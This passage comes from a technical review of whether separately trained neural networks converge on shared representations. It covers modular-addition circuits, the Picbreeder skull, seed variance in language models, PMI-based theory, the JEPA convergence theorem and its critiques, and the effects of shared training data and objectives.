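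A projection can still lose information. The disc puts 10 + 3 and 3 + 10 at the same point, while the torus keeps them apart. The networks therefore group inputs differently in their middle layers, but they agree by the output, where the order of the numbers doesn't matter. This difference is fairly harmless for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because every network ends up with the one quantity the task depends on.

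*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes all these networks as using one abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. On a 12-hour clock, only 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by both 3 and 4. The networks combine similar but less exact information from each circle. Different networks use different circles, but relabelling the numbers can turn one circle into another, so the solutions are equivalent.

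This description is more useful than one so abstract that it could make almost any two procedures look alike, because it predicts that the number of circles should grow only with the logarithm of the clock's size. McCracken and colleagues confirmed this prediction across many sizes.

### When the explanations differ

In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda studied a wider family of tasks called group operations. In one task, a network has to predict which of the 120 possible reorderings of five objects results from applying one reordering and then another. They concluded that the networks turn each reordering into a matrix (a table of numbers), multiply the two matrices, and choose the reordering that best matches the product.

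Several families of matrices work for this task. Across 50 random starts, most networks learned two families, but the number and choice of families varied. Chughtai and colleagues therefore distinguish strong universality, in which similarly trained networks all learn the same features and circuits, from weak universality, in which they follow common principles but implement them somewhat arbitrarily. Their results support only the weak form.

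Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, examined networks trained on the same problem and found a different algorithm, based on subgroups (smaller sets of reorderings in which combining any two gives another in the set). *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) points out that the pattern Stander and colleagues observed guarantees correct answers only under further conditions, which they did not explicitly check. This disagreement is between explanations of similar networks, so it isn't evidence that the networks differ. It also shows that algorithms are hard to count, even in networks with a single hidden layer.

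### The same skull from two networks

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still be organised differently. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, demonstrated this with Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. A small network drew each picture by computing every pixel's colour from its position. An evolutionary algorithm altered the networks between choices, with no fixed target.

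One of the resulting pictures was a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the network that generated it into a standard layered form, then used gradient descent to train a second network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull. The two pictures are practically identical. Because the networks' only inputs are pixel positions, the researchers could also draw each neuron's output as a picture.

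In the evolved network, the neurons' pictures were symmetrical from the early layers on, and different neurons corresponded to the eyes, nose and mouth. Changing one weight could make the skull open its mouth or wink. In the trained network, the neurons' pictures were an irregular patchwork, symmetry appeared only at the output, and changing one weight distorted the whole output picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation, because it splits single concepts into pieces and mixes them with unrelated concepts.

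The disorder in the trained network remained when Kumar and colleagues plotted its main directions of variation and when they changed many weights at once in random directions. They ran these tests to check whether the network would look just as orderly in different coordinates.

The evolved and trained networks produce matching outputs but group the parts of the skull differently internally. The evolved network represents the two sides of the skull largely as one thing, while the trained network represents them as two. This is a small counterexample to the idea that any capable learner will find the same structure in the same target.

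The counterexample is limited, as Kumar and colleagues partly acknowledge by calling their setting a toy domain. The training data included every pixel, so the second network gained nothing from representing the symmetry. They also compared gradient descent with evolution guided by people, so their results don't show whether two networks trained by gradient descent would be fractured in the same way.

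Later work suggests that gradient descent doesn't always produce this disorder. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured the share of a network's weights that could change slightly while the picture remained recognisable. After they removed near-duplicate neurons, this share was above zero and peaked at a depth that depended on the picture. The share was zero with three standard methods of removing connections.

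In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained one network to compress the internal values of another, and rewarded the other for being easy to compress. The rewarded network's neurons became more regular, while its output stayed nearly the same. On a modular division task, a small transformer trained with this method needed about one-twelfth as much training before it could solve new problems. A network's internal organisation therefore depends on what training rewards as well as on the data.

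### What a network cannot tell apart

Comparing two networks on ordinary photographs can miss differences in what they treat as the same, because they may agree on every photograph tested but group other inputs differently. Model metamers test this more directly. To make one, a researcher records one layer's response to a picture and then adjusts a synthetic input until it produces the same response. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports that Feather and colleagues found in 2023 that metamers made from deep layers looked like noise to people. Other networks usually can't recognise such metamers either, according to *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025), which suggests that they reflect peculiarities of a single network.

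*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) measured the degree to which input changes that leave one network's representation unchanged also leave another's unchanged. Copies of a network trained from different random starts shared less of this invariance in their later layers than in their early ones. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause mistakes, made the copies much more alike at every layer.

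This is the most direct evidence against shared abstractions between copies, because it tests what each network discards. Its weakness is that metamers can be very unlike any natural picture, and ordinary training does little to determine how a network responds to them. Two networks could agree about every dog they are likely to encounter and still differ on such inputs, so their agreement gives little assurance about how an AI system will apply its concept of a dog in an unfamiliar case.

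### Language models from different random starts

If larger models converge, the differences between training runs should shrink with size. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, tested this with five runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They measured how much two runs differed in their predictions of the next token:

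divergence = Σ p log(p / q)

Here p and q are the probabilities that the two runs give to each possible token, and identical predictions give zero. The runs went through four phases:

1. Until about step 16, all runs gave nearly equal probability to every token, so they were fairly similar.
2. Until about step 256, they became more similar as they learned how common each token is.
3. Until about step 2,000, they moved apart as they began to use context, although every run was still improving.
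4. After that, the larger models slowly became more similar again. The smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

Two models can therefore both get better at predicting text while becoming less like each other. Larger models agreed more by the end, but unevenly. Runs agreed well on common words and on function words such as "the". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and they ended further apart on rare tokens than they had begun.

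This result fits poorly with the idea of natural abstractions, which nouns usually describe. But the study compared the models' predictions, not their representations, and two models could share a concept of a tree and still disagree about whether "tree" is the next word. The largest model in the study was also tiny by current standards.

Studies that looked inside small language models found more stability. *PolyPythias* (2025), which covers ten runs at each of five sizes, concludes that training is largely stable, with some exceptions. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found that four models trained from different random starts shared their large-scale structure. They differed most clearly in how one part of that structure, related to spacing, developed during training.

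Some traces of a model's random starting weights seem to be permanent. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found that language models kept a detectable fingerprint of these weights after training on about 10 billion tokens, and that training on the same data in the same order did not remove the differences between fingerprints. A fingerprint can help identify where a model came from, but it is no reason to think that the models have different concepts, so on present evidence it is best treated as noise.

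Larger models do not always differ less between training runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on the same language task. The smaller model's error rates had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 on an unlimited test set, so most of the apparent difference between its runs was noise from the limited test set. The larger model's runs differed more, with standard deviations of 2.24 and an estimated 2.08, and most of that difference was real.

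### Do narrow tasks explain the differences?

Most of the clearest differences come from narrow tasks, such as adding numbers, drawing one skull or sorting small pictures into ten categories. A network that has to do many things well may have fewer possible solutions than one trained on a narrow task. If so, these differences are weak evidence about large general-purpose models.

However, networks trained separately on a narrow task can still have similar overall geometry. *Visual perception of liquids* describes 100 copies of one network, trained on a single visual task with different starting weights and orders of examples. Their internal activity was very similar as measured by CKA, with scores only slightly below 1 in the first layer, though CKA can overlook differences along directions with little variance.

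Mehrer and colleagues' results can't settle whether the reply is right, because the networks they compared differed in design and training as well as in the breadth of their task. Copies of AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a much broader dataset than CIFAR-10, shared 62% of their variance at their least similar layer, compared with 44% for the original network, which fits the reply. But copies of a third design, trained only on CIFAR-10, shared at least 71% at every layer. AlexNet was also trained with dropout, which switches off neurons at random, and dropout alone raised the original network's figure for the last layer from 44% to as much as 65%.

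The results for language are also mixed. McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT all started from its broad pretraining, but they diverged after a second, narrow round of training. Fehlauer and colleagues trained their models on a broad task throughout, and the runs still disagreed most about rare words. This suggests that a broad task constrains a model mainly where it provides many examples.

Dropout and adversarial training better support the general idea, since both add demands and make copies more alike. But those demands come from the training method, not a wider range of tasks. A cleaner test would train copies of one network on a growing set of tasks, keeping the design and training method fixed, and check whether the copies increasingly ignore the same differences.

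## Theories of why networks would converge

Huh and colleagues describe three pressures behind convergence, each of which depends on an assumption that is easy to miss. The first is that broad training may leave a network fewer ways to succeed, in which case separately trained networks should become more alike as their training broadens. The other two are the growing size of networks and a bias towards simple solutions.

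### Three pressures and what they assume

Huh and colleagues propose that training on many tasks pushes networks toward similar representations, which they call the multitask scaling hypothesis. Any representation that works for twenty tasks also works for ten of them, so adding tasks can only narrow the set of representations that work. Each training example adds another constraint, and an objective such as next-word prediction combines many tasks in one. Cao and Yamins had earlier called this idea the contravariance principle, which holds that a hard goal has fewer solutions than an easy one.

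The argument holds only if the remaining solutions are similar, and having fewer solutions does not guarantee this. The tasks must also constrain the representation itself. A raw photograph already contains the information needed to name a fruit and judge its ripeness, so powerful enough later layers could do both tasks from almost any representation that keeps this information. Extra tasks narrow the options only if the later layers are too simple to do most of the processing.

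According to the capacity hypothesis, larger networks converge because they can express more functions, so they are more likely to be able to express the best representation for their objective. Small networks may be unable to express it, and two small networks of different designs may learn different approximations. This assumes that there is a single best representation, that training finds it, and that different objectives have the same optimum. Kumar and colleagues' two skull networks show that a best output doesn't always determine a best representation.

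Larger networks can also fit the same data in more ways, which on its own would make them less alike. Huh and colleagues respond with the simplicity bias hypothesis, which holds that networks favour simple fits and larger networks favour them more strongly. Some of this bias comes from deliberate techniques such as dropout, and some seems to come from ordinary training. If the laws of nature are simple, as many scientists believe, a simple representation might also be close to reality. This explanation of convergence assumes that the same solutions are simple for every kind of network. Zhong and colleagues' modular-addition networks suggest otherwise, since strong attention favoured the Clock procedure and weak attention favoured Pizza.

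Even if all three pressures are real, they leave open what networks converge on. Huh and colleagues propose one candidate, which they derive for an idealised world.

### From co-occurrence to similarity

The idealised world is a sequence of discrete events. Let P(a, b) be the probability that two events from nearby moments are a and b, and let P(a) be the overall probability of a. A contrastive learner receives pairs of observations, some from nearby moments and some drawn independently, and has to tell the two kinds apart. It estimates the log odds that a pair came from nearby moments by taking the inner product of its vectors for the two observations.

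If a share q of the training pairs come from nearby moments, Bayes' rule gives the correct odds:

odds = q P(a, b) / ((1 − q) P(a) P(b))

Taking logarithms separates the part that depends on the events from the part that doesn't:

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + log [q / (1 − q)]

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b, the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. The second term is the same for every pair, so a perfect contrastive learner's inner products equal PMI plus a constant.

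Suppose the only events are red, orange and blue, and that 16 typical nearby pairs divide up as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | red | orange | blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| orange | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| blue | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Red and orange each have a probability of 1/4, and blue has a probability of 1/2. Red followed by orange makes up 1/16 of the pairs, the share expected by chance (1/4 × 1/4), so its PMI is log₂ 1 = 0. Red followed by blue also makes up 1/16, but the share expected by chance is 1/8, so its PMI is −1. Red followed by red is twice as common as expected by chance, so its PMI is 1. Blue followed by blue is 1.5 times as common, so its PMI is log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58.

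If training supplies two nearby pairs for every random one, the constant is log₂ 2 = 1. These vectors then solve the problem, apart from rounding:

- red: (1.41, 0, 0)
- orange: (0.71, 1.22, 0)
- blue: (0, 0, 1.26)

The inner product is 1 for red and orange and 0 for red and blue, in each case one more than the PMI.

The step to other modalities requires bijective observations, meaning that each event has its own distinct reading. A camera records a red pixel whenever a red event happens, and a text contains the word "red". Replacing events with pixels or words changes the labels on the table but none of the counts, so both modalities have the same PMI:

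⟨f_image(a), f_image(b)⟩ − c_image = PMI(a, b) = ⟨f_text(a), f_text(b)⟩ − c_text

The constants cancel out of the distance between any two vectors, so an image network and a text network would place the three colours at the same distances from one another, even though neither had processed the other's data.

Now suppose that the text is in a language with one word, "warm", for both red and orange. The text network's table has only two rows:

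| | warm | blue |
|---|---|---|
| warm | 6 | 2 |
| blue | 2 | 6 |

The PMI of "warm" with itself is log₂ 1.5, or 0.58. In the images, the PMI was 1 for red with red and 0 for red with orange, so neither value equals the one for "warm". The PMI of "warm" with "blue" is still −1, because red and orange have the same PMI with blue in this example. The two networks match on the broad division between warm colors and blue but differ on the finer one between red and orange, much as Koepke and colleagues found with real pictures and captions.

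Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails when observations lose information, and they used longer captions to probe this limit. The proof also requires that both networks receive observations of the same sequence of events. Text can violate this condition because writers often mention what is unusual and leave out what is obvious. Even precise words can therefore co-occur at quite different rates from the things they name.

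Inner products must also be able to reproduce the PMI table. In the colour example, without the added constant, the sum of the three vectors would need a squared length of about −1.4, which is impossible. Huh and colleagues prove that a suitable constant exists if each event recurs often enough at nearby moments and the PMIs of different events are close enough together. They admit that this condition is somewhat strict but doubt that convergence needs an exact solution.

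The derivation covers contrastive learners, whereas most language models predict the next word. It also does not use low-dimensional summaries, the subject of the natural latent theorem. Two networks that matched the full PMI table would encode all the same pairwise statistics of the world, whether or not those statistics could be summarised in a few concepts.

### A test with colours

Huh and colleagues tested whether co-occurrence leads to similar representations on real data by comparing colours in images and in language. For images, they sampled 300,000 pairs of CIFAR-10 pixels at most four pixels apart. They calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of each pair of colours, treated a high PMI as a short distance, and looked for the three-dimensional arrangement of colours that best fitted these distances.

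For language, the researchers put each of 20 colour words into three short sentences, such as "This color is red", and averaged the resulting vectors for each word. They did this with two language models, one trained contrastively and one trained to predict missing words. They then rotated, shifted, scaled and, where necessary, mirrored each arrangement of colours to fit CIELAB, a colour space designed so that equal distances look like equal differences to people.

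The images and both language models gave roughly the same layout as human perception. An earlier study by Abdou and colleagues had found this match for language and reported that it was closer in larger models.

The result illustrates the theory but tests only part of it. Huh and colleagues calculated PMI directly for pixels, but for language they used the distances inside trained models. The two kinds of co-occurrence also differ, since neighbouring pixels often belong to the same surface while neighbouring words belong to the same sentence. The match between the layouts is notable given these differences, but it doesn't confirm that images and text have equal PMI. Colour is also an unusually favourable test case, because a few dimensions describe it well and people named the colours by how they look.

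### When equal predictions force equal representations

A different line of theory starts from what networks predict. A representation is identifiable if a network's predictions determine it, apart from some specified kind of transformation. Roeder and colleagues showed in 2021 that this holds for a broad class of models, including those that choose a next token y in a context x as follows:

p(y | x) = exp(h(x) · w_y) / Σ exp(h(x) · w_v)

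Here h(x) is the final representation of the context, w_y is a vector for the token y, and the sum runs over all tokens v. Comparing y with a reference token 0 removes the denominator:

log p(y | x) − log p(0 | x) = h(x) · (w_y − w_0)

If a second model makes exactly the same predictions, the left side is the same for both models. With enough sufficiently varied tokens, these equations determine that h(x) = A h′(x), where h′ is the second model's representation and the matrix A is the same for every context.

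Two language models that learn the same text distribution must have linearly related final layers, which explains some of their similarity without reference to the structure of the world. But a linear map can change distances and nearest neighbours. The result also doesn't constrain earlier layers, and it can't explain similarity between an image network and a language model, because they make no predictions in common.

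Real models never make exactly the same predictions. Nielsen and colleagues showed in 2025 that nearly equal predictions can come from very different representations, because models can differ almost entirely in probabilities that are close to zero. A small invented case shows how. Two models have to name one of four things, and they give the names these vectors:

| Name | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
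| apple | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| orange | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| dog | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| cat | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

In each model, the context vector is ten times the vector for the right name. The right name then scores 10, the opposite name scores −10, and the other two score 0. Both models give the right name a probability of about 0.9999, so their predictions are almost identical. But "dog" is opposite "apple" in model E, while "orange" is opposite "apple" in model F. A linear map keeps opposite vectors opposite, so no linear map can turn one arrangement into the other.

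The difference appears only in the probabilities of wrong answers. After an apple, model E gives "dog" a probability of about two in a billion, and model F gives it about 45 in a million. Training mostly rewards a high probability for the right answer, so it has little effect on such differences. Nielsen and colleagues also defined a stricter measure of how close two models' predictions are, and closeness on this measure does guarantee similar representations. In their synthetic experiments, wider networks were closer on this measure.

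*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) addresses the same question for world models. A transducer is a system that receives an action, produces an output and updates its hidden state. Two transducers can behave identically but have different numbers of states. For example, a system that alternates between outputting 0 and 1 needs only two states, and a version with four can be reduced to two by merging states that give the same predictions.

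Cifuentes proves that nearly equal behaviour gives nearly equal minimal models for two restricted kinds of transducer. In one kind, the states are vectors. The other kind is predictive, so its hidden state gives no information about the future beyond what is in the history of actions and outputs. For vector transducers of finite size, when the difference in behaviour is small, the structural difference is at most proportional to it. This does not hold for transducers in general, and some simple behaviours have implementations that remain very different even when the comparison allows for errors.

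This answer is more encouraging than Nielsen and colleagues' result, but it applies to minimal models. Large networks have plenty of room for superfluous states, so something like the simplicity bias would have to make them minimal. Researchers have found partial evidence of predictive transducers inside trained networks, but Cifuentes knows of no experiment that has found the vector kind.

### A theorem about training pairs

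Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, prove convergence for a different family of learners. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns from positive pairs, which are inputs that its designer treats as two views of one thing. Its loss has two terms:

loss = average of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² over positive pairs + anti-collapse term

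The first term pulls the two vectors in a pair together. A network could satisfy it by giving every input the same vector, so the second term spreads the vectors out. In the version with the most complete proof, each of the k numbers in a vector must have mean 0 and variance 1 and be uncorrelated with the others.

The central argument rests on the assumptions that each modality gives every state of the world a distinct reading, and that positive pairs join any two states as often in one modality as in the other. The image network and the text network are then trained on the same optimisation problem with different labels on the inputs. If that problem has only one best solution, apart from rotations, the two networks must end up with rotated copies of the same representation.

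Balestriero and LeCun show when there is only one solution by treating the states as points in a graph, with stronger links between states that form positive pairs more often. The network learns the k patterns of values that vary least between linked states. The solution is unique if the k-th pattern varies less than the next one, and arbitrary if the two vary equally.

This proof extends an earlier one by Ziyin and Chuang, which covered only deep linear networks. It still requires a finite world, perfect training and observations that lose no information. It also still requires equal co-occurrence statistics, although this requirement now applies to the training pairs. If the pairs differ between modalities, a further theorem limits how far apart the representations can be.

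Balestriero and LeCun then ask which pairs a designer should use. Two captions of one photograph share little except the scene, and they call these good views. Two corrupted copies of one caption also share its wording, and two crops of one photograph share its lighting and viewpoint. They call these bad views, because a network can match them by representing details that the other modality lacks. If ρ is the average share of its representation that a network devotes to the scene, on a suitable scale from 0 to 1, they prove that

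error after the best rotation ≥ 2k(1 − ρ)

where ρ is the lower of the two networks' values.

Next-token prediction can be written in a similar form. Its loss is −h(x) · w_y + log Σ exp(h(x) · w_v), where the first term pulls the context's representation h(x) towards the vector of its next token and the second prevents collapse. Balestriero and LeCun note that next-token prediction determines the representation only up to an invertible linear map, whereas their theorem determines it up to a rotation. The positive pair is a text and its continuation, which share an author, a style and a subject. They infer from this that language models use much of their representation to encode wording, and that this is why these models come to resemble vision models mainly through scale. The inference is heuristic, because their formal result on bad views doesn't cover next-token prediction, and they treat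 the inference as a prediction to test.

### Testing the pairs

They first tested the prediction on Flickr30k, a set of photographs with five human captions each. Text networks of the same size and basic design learned from the same captions with different objectives, and a separate image network learned from the photographs. The neighbour score was 0.062 with good views, 0.047 with bad views and 0.042 with next-token prediction, compared with 0.010 by chance. Giving the next-token model two captions of the same photograph in sequence raised its score only to 0.043, so the objective mattered more than access to both captions.

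The results also gave some support to the proposed mechanism. With k = 32, the scene accounted for 0.80 of the good-view network's representation on the ρ scale, compared with 0.61 for next-token prediction. The error against DINOv2 was 33.5 for the good-view network, with a lower bound of 12.6, and 40.3 for next-token prediction, with a lower bound of 25.1. Unrelated representations would give an error of 64. As predicted, the good-view network had the smaller error, but it was still much larger than its lower bound.

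Balestriero and LeCun then trained text networks on the texts that accompany up to 940 million web images. These are the neighbour scores with a mid-sized DINOv2 on Huh and colleagues' 1,024 Wikipedia pairs:

| Text network | Parameters | Neighbour score |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA with good views | 109 million | 0.184 |
| Next-token prediction on the same texts | 109 million | 0.111 |
| JEPA with bad views of the same texts | 109 million | 0.088 |
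| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 0.154 |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 0.151 |

The 0.184 score is the mean of three runs. A fourth run with twice the weight on the anti-collapse term scored 0.121, and Balestriero and LeCun chose the lower weight after seeing that result. The benchmark therefore influenced the recipe, but the mean of all four runs, 0.168, is still higher than the score of any language model they tested.

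They also report that training with good views takes 42 times fewer samples than next-token prediction. The good-view network scored 0.109 after 21.6 million samples, and the next-token model scored 0.111 after 900 million. But each good-view sample contains three texts, so the good-view network used only 14 times fewer text tokens. They did not score earlier checkpoints of the next-token model, which might have reached the same level sooner, and the two runs used different batch sizes and learning rates. In a cleaner comparison, smaller networks trained on 21.6 million samples scored 0.108 with good views and 0.071 with next-token prediction.

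### Captions written by a model that sees images

The web experiments have a more serious problem. Each image came with three texts: the alt-text from the web page and two captions written by LLaVA, a model that takes in images through CLIP. Two-thirds of the texts therefore came from a system that had already learned to connect pictures with words. Balestriero and LeCun call the source of good views their main caveat, and they ran controls to measure its effect:

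| Images | Texts for each image | Pairs | Neighbour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.24 million | Alt-text and two LLaVA captions | Good | 0.107 |
| 2.24 million | Alt-text and a paraphrase by a text-only model | Good | 0.060 |
| 2.24 million | Alt-text | Bad | 0.055 |
| 50 million | Alt-text and two LLaVA captions | Good | 0.125 |
| 50 million | Alt-text and two LLaVA captions | Bad | 0.063 |
| 50 million | Two LLaVA captions | Good | 0.096 |
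| 50 million | Two LLaVA captions | Bad | 0.092 |

Without the captioning model, the score falls from 0.107 to 0.060, only slightly better than with bad views of the alt-text and well below the 0.102 that the smallest Qwen2.5 model scores on the same test. The loss of visual information may not explain the whole drop, because a paraphrase is a weaker kind of good view than an independent description. But nobody has shown that a text JEPA can outscore large language models without using captions from a model that processes images.

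The last two rows also weaken the claim that the gain comes from the views rather than the texts. When both texts come from LLaVA, good views add only 0.004 to the neighbour score. They help more on a test that uses a fitted rotation to find the right Flickr caption for each picture, where the success rate rises from 32.5% to 38.6%.

The text network never processes images, so its training is literally separate. However, visual information still enters through the LLaVA captions and the decision to pair texts that describe the same image. The Flickr experiment uses captions written by people instead of LLaVA, but it still groups them by photograph. It is good evidence that the choice of pairs affects similarity, but weaker evidence that text and images lead to the same representation on their own.

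An experiment with video frames suggests that networks trained on similar kinds of pairs have more similar representations, even when the pairs are poor. DINOv2, which learned from crops of single photographs, had a neighbour score of 0.144 with an image network trained on crops and 0.132 with one trained on different frames of the same clip. The frames are the better views according to the theory, but DINOv2 was more similar to the network whose pairs resembled its own, as Balestriero and LeCun's theorem predicts. Two networks can therefore have similar representations because their designers made the same choice about which inputs to pair.

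### Does the theorem reach the experiments?

Two replies appeared in November 2026. In *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, Li (2026) points out that if both members of every positive pair show the same state of the world, the pairs never link different states. The first term of the loss is then zero for any function of the state, so the solution is far from unique.

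An example with three equally common colours shows this. With k = 1, one network could give red, orange and blue the values 1.22, −1.22 and 0, which separate red from orange. Another could give them 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41, which separate blue from the other two. Both sets have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and both match every positive pair perfectly. Yet the two sets are uncorrelated, and reversing the sign, the only rotation available in one dimension, doesn't make them match.

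This objection does not apply to the theorem itself, whose formal statement allows positive pairs to join different but related states. Li accepts this but argues that the experiments still fall outside the theorem because captions lose information. Balestriero and LeCun likewise say that no experiment meets all the theorem's conditions. Their good views on Flickr were always captions of the same photograph, so something else must connect different scenes. Captions of different scenes share words, and networks tend to treat similar inputs alike, so the simplicity bias may connect the scenes in a way the theorem leaves out.

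Xu (2026), in *Good Views Are Not Enough*, examines the anti-collapse term used in the experiments, which pushes the vectors towards a bell-shaped distribution. Balestriero and LeCun assumed without proof that the solution is unique for this term. Xu constructs a case with two scenes and two views of each. A network that represents only the scene can produce just two values, which fit a bell curve badly. Splitting each scene according to an irrelevant detail gives four values and a better fit. The total loss is at least 0.418 for any scene-only network but below 0.369 for one that splits the scenes, so every best solution retains some of the irrelevant detail. Xu doesn't show that the effect is large in real training.

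Xu also tested whether such detail is irrelevant. In a synthetic task, the next token depended both on the scene and on a detail that changed between views of the same scene. The JEPA's representation matched the scene more closely than a next-token model's did, but a simple classifier predicted the token less well from the JEPA's representation (average loss 0.67, compared with 0.39). When the token depended only on the scene, the JEPA did slightly better. Adding tasks should therefore bring networks from different modalities closer together only when those tasks depend on information that the modalities share.

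## How much is due to shared data, objectives and architectures

The rival to the Platonic explanation is that models agree because people build them alike. Large models learn from overlapping internet data, with a few objectives, on much the same architecture, and researchers keep the versions that behave most like humans. Pairing training inputs in the same way can also make two networks alike. If these shared choices fully explain the similarity between models, that similarity is evidence about how the AI industry works rather than about the structure of the world.

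The models' training data clearly overlap. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* that GPT, Llama, PaLM, Jamba and Phi all learned from parts of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. GPT, Llama and PaLM also learned from Wikipedia and books. Shang and colleagues concede that completely independent training data are unattainable at the scale of today's models. In this literature, "independently trained" usually means that the models had different designs and training procedures, not that they learned from different data.

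### Where the two explanations disagree

Today's models could be similar because they learn the same abstractions or because they share data, objectives and architectures. Both explanations are consistent with similarity increasing with scale, since the largest models also tend to train on more of the same web data. But if the second explanation is right, two equally capable models with separate data, different objectives and different architectures should be hardly more alike than chance, and models should group by training data or design, regardless of ability.

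Training data can affect a network's representations even if the Platonic hypothesis is true. Two small samples of photographs each capture only part of the same world, so networks trained on them should differ at first. The hypothesis requires this difference to shrink as models and datasets grow, even if the data come from different sources. If networks converge because they share training data, there is no reason to expect the difference to shrink unless the datasets become more alike.

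### Varying the training data

Li and colleagues trained pairs of networks on datasets that shared anywhere from none to all of their examples, keeping dataset size, task and architecture fixed. The networks were small: image classifiers, an image autoencoder, and language models trained on Shakespeare or simple stories. CKA rose with the overlap in nearly every case, both on new examples of the training material and on unfamiliar test sets. The two networks in each pair had the same architecture, so Gröger and colleagues' objection to raw CKA scores matters less here than in comparisons across model sizes.

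This is good evidence that sharing data makes networks more alike. But even the networks with zero overlap were trained on separate samples from one collection, such as different photographs of the same ten categories, so the experiment did not test data from different sources.

*A theory of platonic representations in language models* comes closer to such a test, using artificial languages. Its sentences come from trees four levels deep in which every symbol splits into two, so each sentence has 16 words. Two languages share the rules for the upper levels of the tree, which stand for meaning, but have different rules and symbols lower down. The researchers trained one transformer on each language and then gave the two networks translations of the same sentences. The networks' middle layers were similar, although the languages had no words in common. In networks trained on both languages,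 similarity was greater when the languages shared more levels, and it appeared only with enough training data for the network to learn some of the shared rules.

In this experiment, the networks resemble each other because the same hidden structure produced their data, as the Platonic hypothesis proposes. However, the researchers built that structure in, and both networks had the same design and objective. The experiment shows that a common source can be enough to make networks similar, but it doesn't show that a common source explains the similarity between Llama and DINOv2.

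They also fitted a linear predictor of a hidden symbol to one language and applied it to the other within the same network. Without training sentences that mixed the two languages, the predictor transferred poorly, however much data the network had. Shared structure may therefore be enough to produce similar distances, while common coordinates require data that connect the two sources. Redshift predictors for the galaxy models likewise failed when moved from one telescope's images to another's.

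The amount of training data may matter too. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, compared all 435 pairs of 30 representations from existing text and image models. They related each pair's similarity to properties such as size, depth, modality, release year and amount of training data. Pairs tended to be more similar when both models had a lot of training data and when both were recent. These properties tend to go together, so the analysis can't isolate the effect of any one.

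Bangachev and colleagues also found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common English words than about rare ones. If f is a word's frequency, the trend is roughly

similarity = a − b/√f

where a and b are positive constants for each pair of models. Statistical error typically shrinks in this way as examples accumulate, so the researchers infer that models are noisy estimates of something common. The trend remained when they compared only nouns, only verbs or only adjectives. But rare words are also the ones whose few examples are most likely to differ between two training sets, so the rival explanation could account for the same curve.

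### Varying the task and the objective

Li and colleagues also varied the task while keeping the pictures identical, and found that CKA between two networks rose as their labels became more alike. Each picture contained a coloured shape and a digit. In the first pair of networks, one learned to name the shape and the other the digit. In later pairs, the labels shared one attribute, and in the last pair both networks named the shape, digit and colour.

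They compared the causes using mutual information, which here measures how well overlap predicts CKA. It was 0.360 for data overlap, 0.566 for task overlap and 0.747 when both rose together. These figures come from different datasets and don't measure how much similarity changes, so they are a poor basis for ranking the causes. In the task experiment, the tasks also became more demanding as they became more alike, because the first two networks had 8 and 10 categories to distinguish, while the last two had 800 each. Huh and colleagues' multitask scaling hypothesis predicts that more demanding tasks would increase similarity on their own.

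Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, tested whether models that represent one set of images similarly also do so on another. They computed CKA for every pair of 64 vision models on 23 datasets, then correlated the pairs' scores between datasets. The average correlation was 0.76, so the ranking of pairs was mostly preserved, though much more so for some models than others. Rankings were most consistent for models trained on images without labels and least consistent for classifiers trained on labels, particularly when the classifiers were paired with models trained on images and text. Architecture and model size had less effect on consistency than the training objective.

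Two models can be consistently dissimilar, so consistency does not imply similarity. The models trained on images and text were the most similar to one another. The effects of objective and data are hard to separate in this collection. For example, only image-text models were trained on the largest datasets, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k was a classifier.

Ciernik and colleagues also found that the link between similarity and performance depends on the test pictures. On ImageNet, many pairs of models were both accurate and dissimilar, but no pair was on datasets limited to one kind of thing, such as flowers. The researchers suggest that varied pictures offer more contextual cues and so more ways to succeed. The ImageNet result counts against the claim that all strong models are alike, because ImageNet is much closer to the variety of the world than a set of flowers is.

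Other work also suggests that the training objective matters. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, a 2025 survey, describes research in which vision models trained with the same label-free objective were more similar even when their architectures differed. Mahner and colleagues, however, conclude that differences in objective, architecture, training data and size do not explain why some dimensions recur across vision models.

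### Varying the architecture

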